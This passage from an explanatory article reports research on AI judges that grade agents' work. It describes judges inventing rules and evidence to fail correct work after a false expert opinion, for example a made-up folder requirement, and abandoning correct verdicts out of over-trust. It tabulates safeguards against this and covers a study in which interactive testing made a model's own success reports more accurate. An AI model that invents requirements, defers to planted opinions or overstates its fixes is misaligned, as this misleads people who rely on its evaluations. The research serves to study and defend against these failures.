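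To see how common this was, the researchers had three models review both of the judge's runs and classify each harmful change. For the two Claude judges, 67–75% of the changes were classified as over-trust, meaning that the judge investigated about as well as before, reached the same conclusion and then reversed its verdict. The remaining changes involved invented evidence or requirements, or a search that stopped too early. Both problems were more common in the smaller open models.

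The share of harmful changes explained by over-trust depended on the question. The classification covered up to eight questions, including broad ratings of quality. Across all four judges, over-trust explained about two-thirds of the harmful changes on some of the broader questions, but 46% when the judge had to say whether the task was complete. On that question, a third of the harmful changes involved invention. A judge that has confirmed every checkable fact can fail the work only for a new reason, which it may make up. One judge invented a rule that the files should have been in a different folder.

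Some cases of over-trust are closer calls than the database example. An agent had to identify five instruments in a museum's collection and called one a huqin, the name for a family of Chinese fiddles. The museum lists it as an erhu, one member of that family. The judge accepted "huqin" in two of three runs without the false opinion and rejected it in all three runs with the false opinion. Either verdict is defensible, and an outside opinion can reasonably change a decision that was already close.

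The more steps the Claude judges took when investigating, the more often they abandoned a correct verdict, while the open models showed the reverse pattern. But the researchers did not control the number of steps. Difficult tasks probably take longer to investigate and also leave more room for doubt, so this result doesn't show that extra checking made the Claude judges easier to mislead.

### Saving the useful corrections

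The opinion sometimes led a judge to do better work. In one case, an agent claimed a film director's published list of favourites included a particular film. The website blocked the judge's access to the page. Without the opinion, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the answer. When told that an expert had found the agent's work incomplete, the judge made the same failed attempts and then found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film.

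About a third of all corrections came from better investigation of this kind. In another 38%, the judge re-read evidence it already had, and in 29% it adopted an opinion that happened to be right. Only the first group clearly shows better judging, and a safeguard should keep those corrections.

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards on Sonnet 4.6. The last column shows the revision formula's output for their results, assuming a judge that starts at 75% accuracy and faces a contradicting opinion every time.

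| Safeguard | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 points |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier opinions | 5% | 12% | −0.8 points |
| Rules drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | −2.8 points |
| A second pass that audits "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% | −4.8 points |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% | −7.3 points |

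According to the paper, the safeguards suppress corrections even more than harmful changes, which is true of three of the four in percentage points. But a judge at 75% accuracy has three right verdicts for every wrong one, so a one-point drop in harmful changes affects three times as many verdicts as a one-point drop in corrections. The instruction not to defer removed 72% of the harmful changes and 60% of the corrections, which nearly eliminates the loss. It was written to resist a known kind of false opinion and may work less well against others. The requirement to cite evidence does more harm than good in this calculation, because it blocks many corrections and hardly any harmful changes.

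The wording of an opinion matters too. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error appeared in an agent's work. A note stating that certain errors were present closed 46–65% of the gap between the errors it had marked before and the full list, compared with 22–24% for a note asking it to check for the same errors. Someone who wants a judge to reconsider should therefore point it to something it can check, without suggesting a verdict.

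A developer could also withhold the opinion from the judge until it has recorded its verdict and evidence. If the verdict and the opinion disagree, a person could review the evidence. This would keep the disagreement useful without giving the judge a chance to defer, although Brown and colleagues did not test it.

### Letting the judge try the product

All of the judges in that experiment had tools, both with and without the false opinion, so it doesn't show whether tools made them harder to mislead than judges that only read text, or how much tools improved their ordinary verdicts. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools improved ordinary verdicts. They work at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California and Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena.

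In "Jagged Judges", the judges assess websites and games written by AI. A program in the browser first clicks, types and scrolls through the product, usually under a model's control, and records what happens. The judge then receives the recording and the code. A game's hero may fall through the floor without triggering an error message, a fault that is hard to notice from the code but obvious to anyone who plays the game.

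The first test used 6,858 pairs of websites that users had voted on. Given only the code, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the users 65.6% of the time. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a recording of up to 30 actions raised it to 69.1%, so more than half of the gain came from the screenshot. A second judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, did no better with the recording than with the code alone. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model uses visual information poorly.

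In the other test, the judge had to decide whether specific features of a game worked. With interaction, the average of its accuracy on working features and its accuracy on broken ones rose from 77.0% to 81.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from broken features, where accuracy rose from 63.0% to 71.1%, compared with a rise from 91.0% to 92.1% on working features. Since the extra evidence improved both figures, the judge had not simply become more likely to find fault. A false opinion, by contrast, shifts verdicts in whichever direction it points.

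The gain depends on how well the program explores. Of three ways of choosing actions, having a model look at the screen after each step and decide what to do next worked best. Random clicks also helped somewhat on ordinary websites but are of little use in a game, where the important actions are hard to list in advance. Within one family of models, the share of broken features that the judge recognised rose from 65.2% for the smallest to 71.1% for the largest.

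Interaction also helped a model correct its own work. GPT 5.6 Luna had up to five rounds to repair broken features in games, checking the result after each attempt. It repaired 55.4% of the features when it could check only the code and 75.5% when it could also play the game, as judged by GPT 5.6 Sol, a stronger model from the same family. Luna's own reports of success were also closer to Sol's assessment when Luna had played the game, so it was less likely to declare a broken feature fixed.
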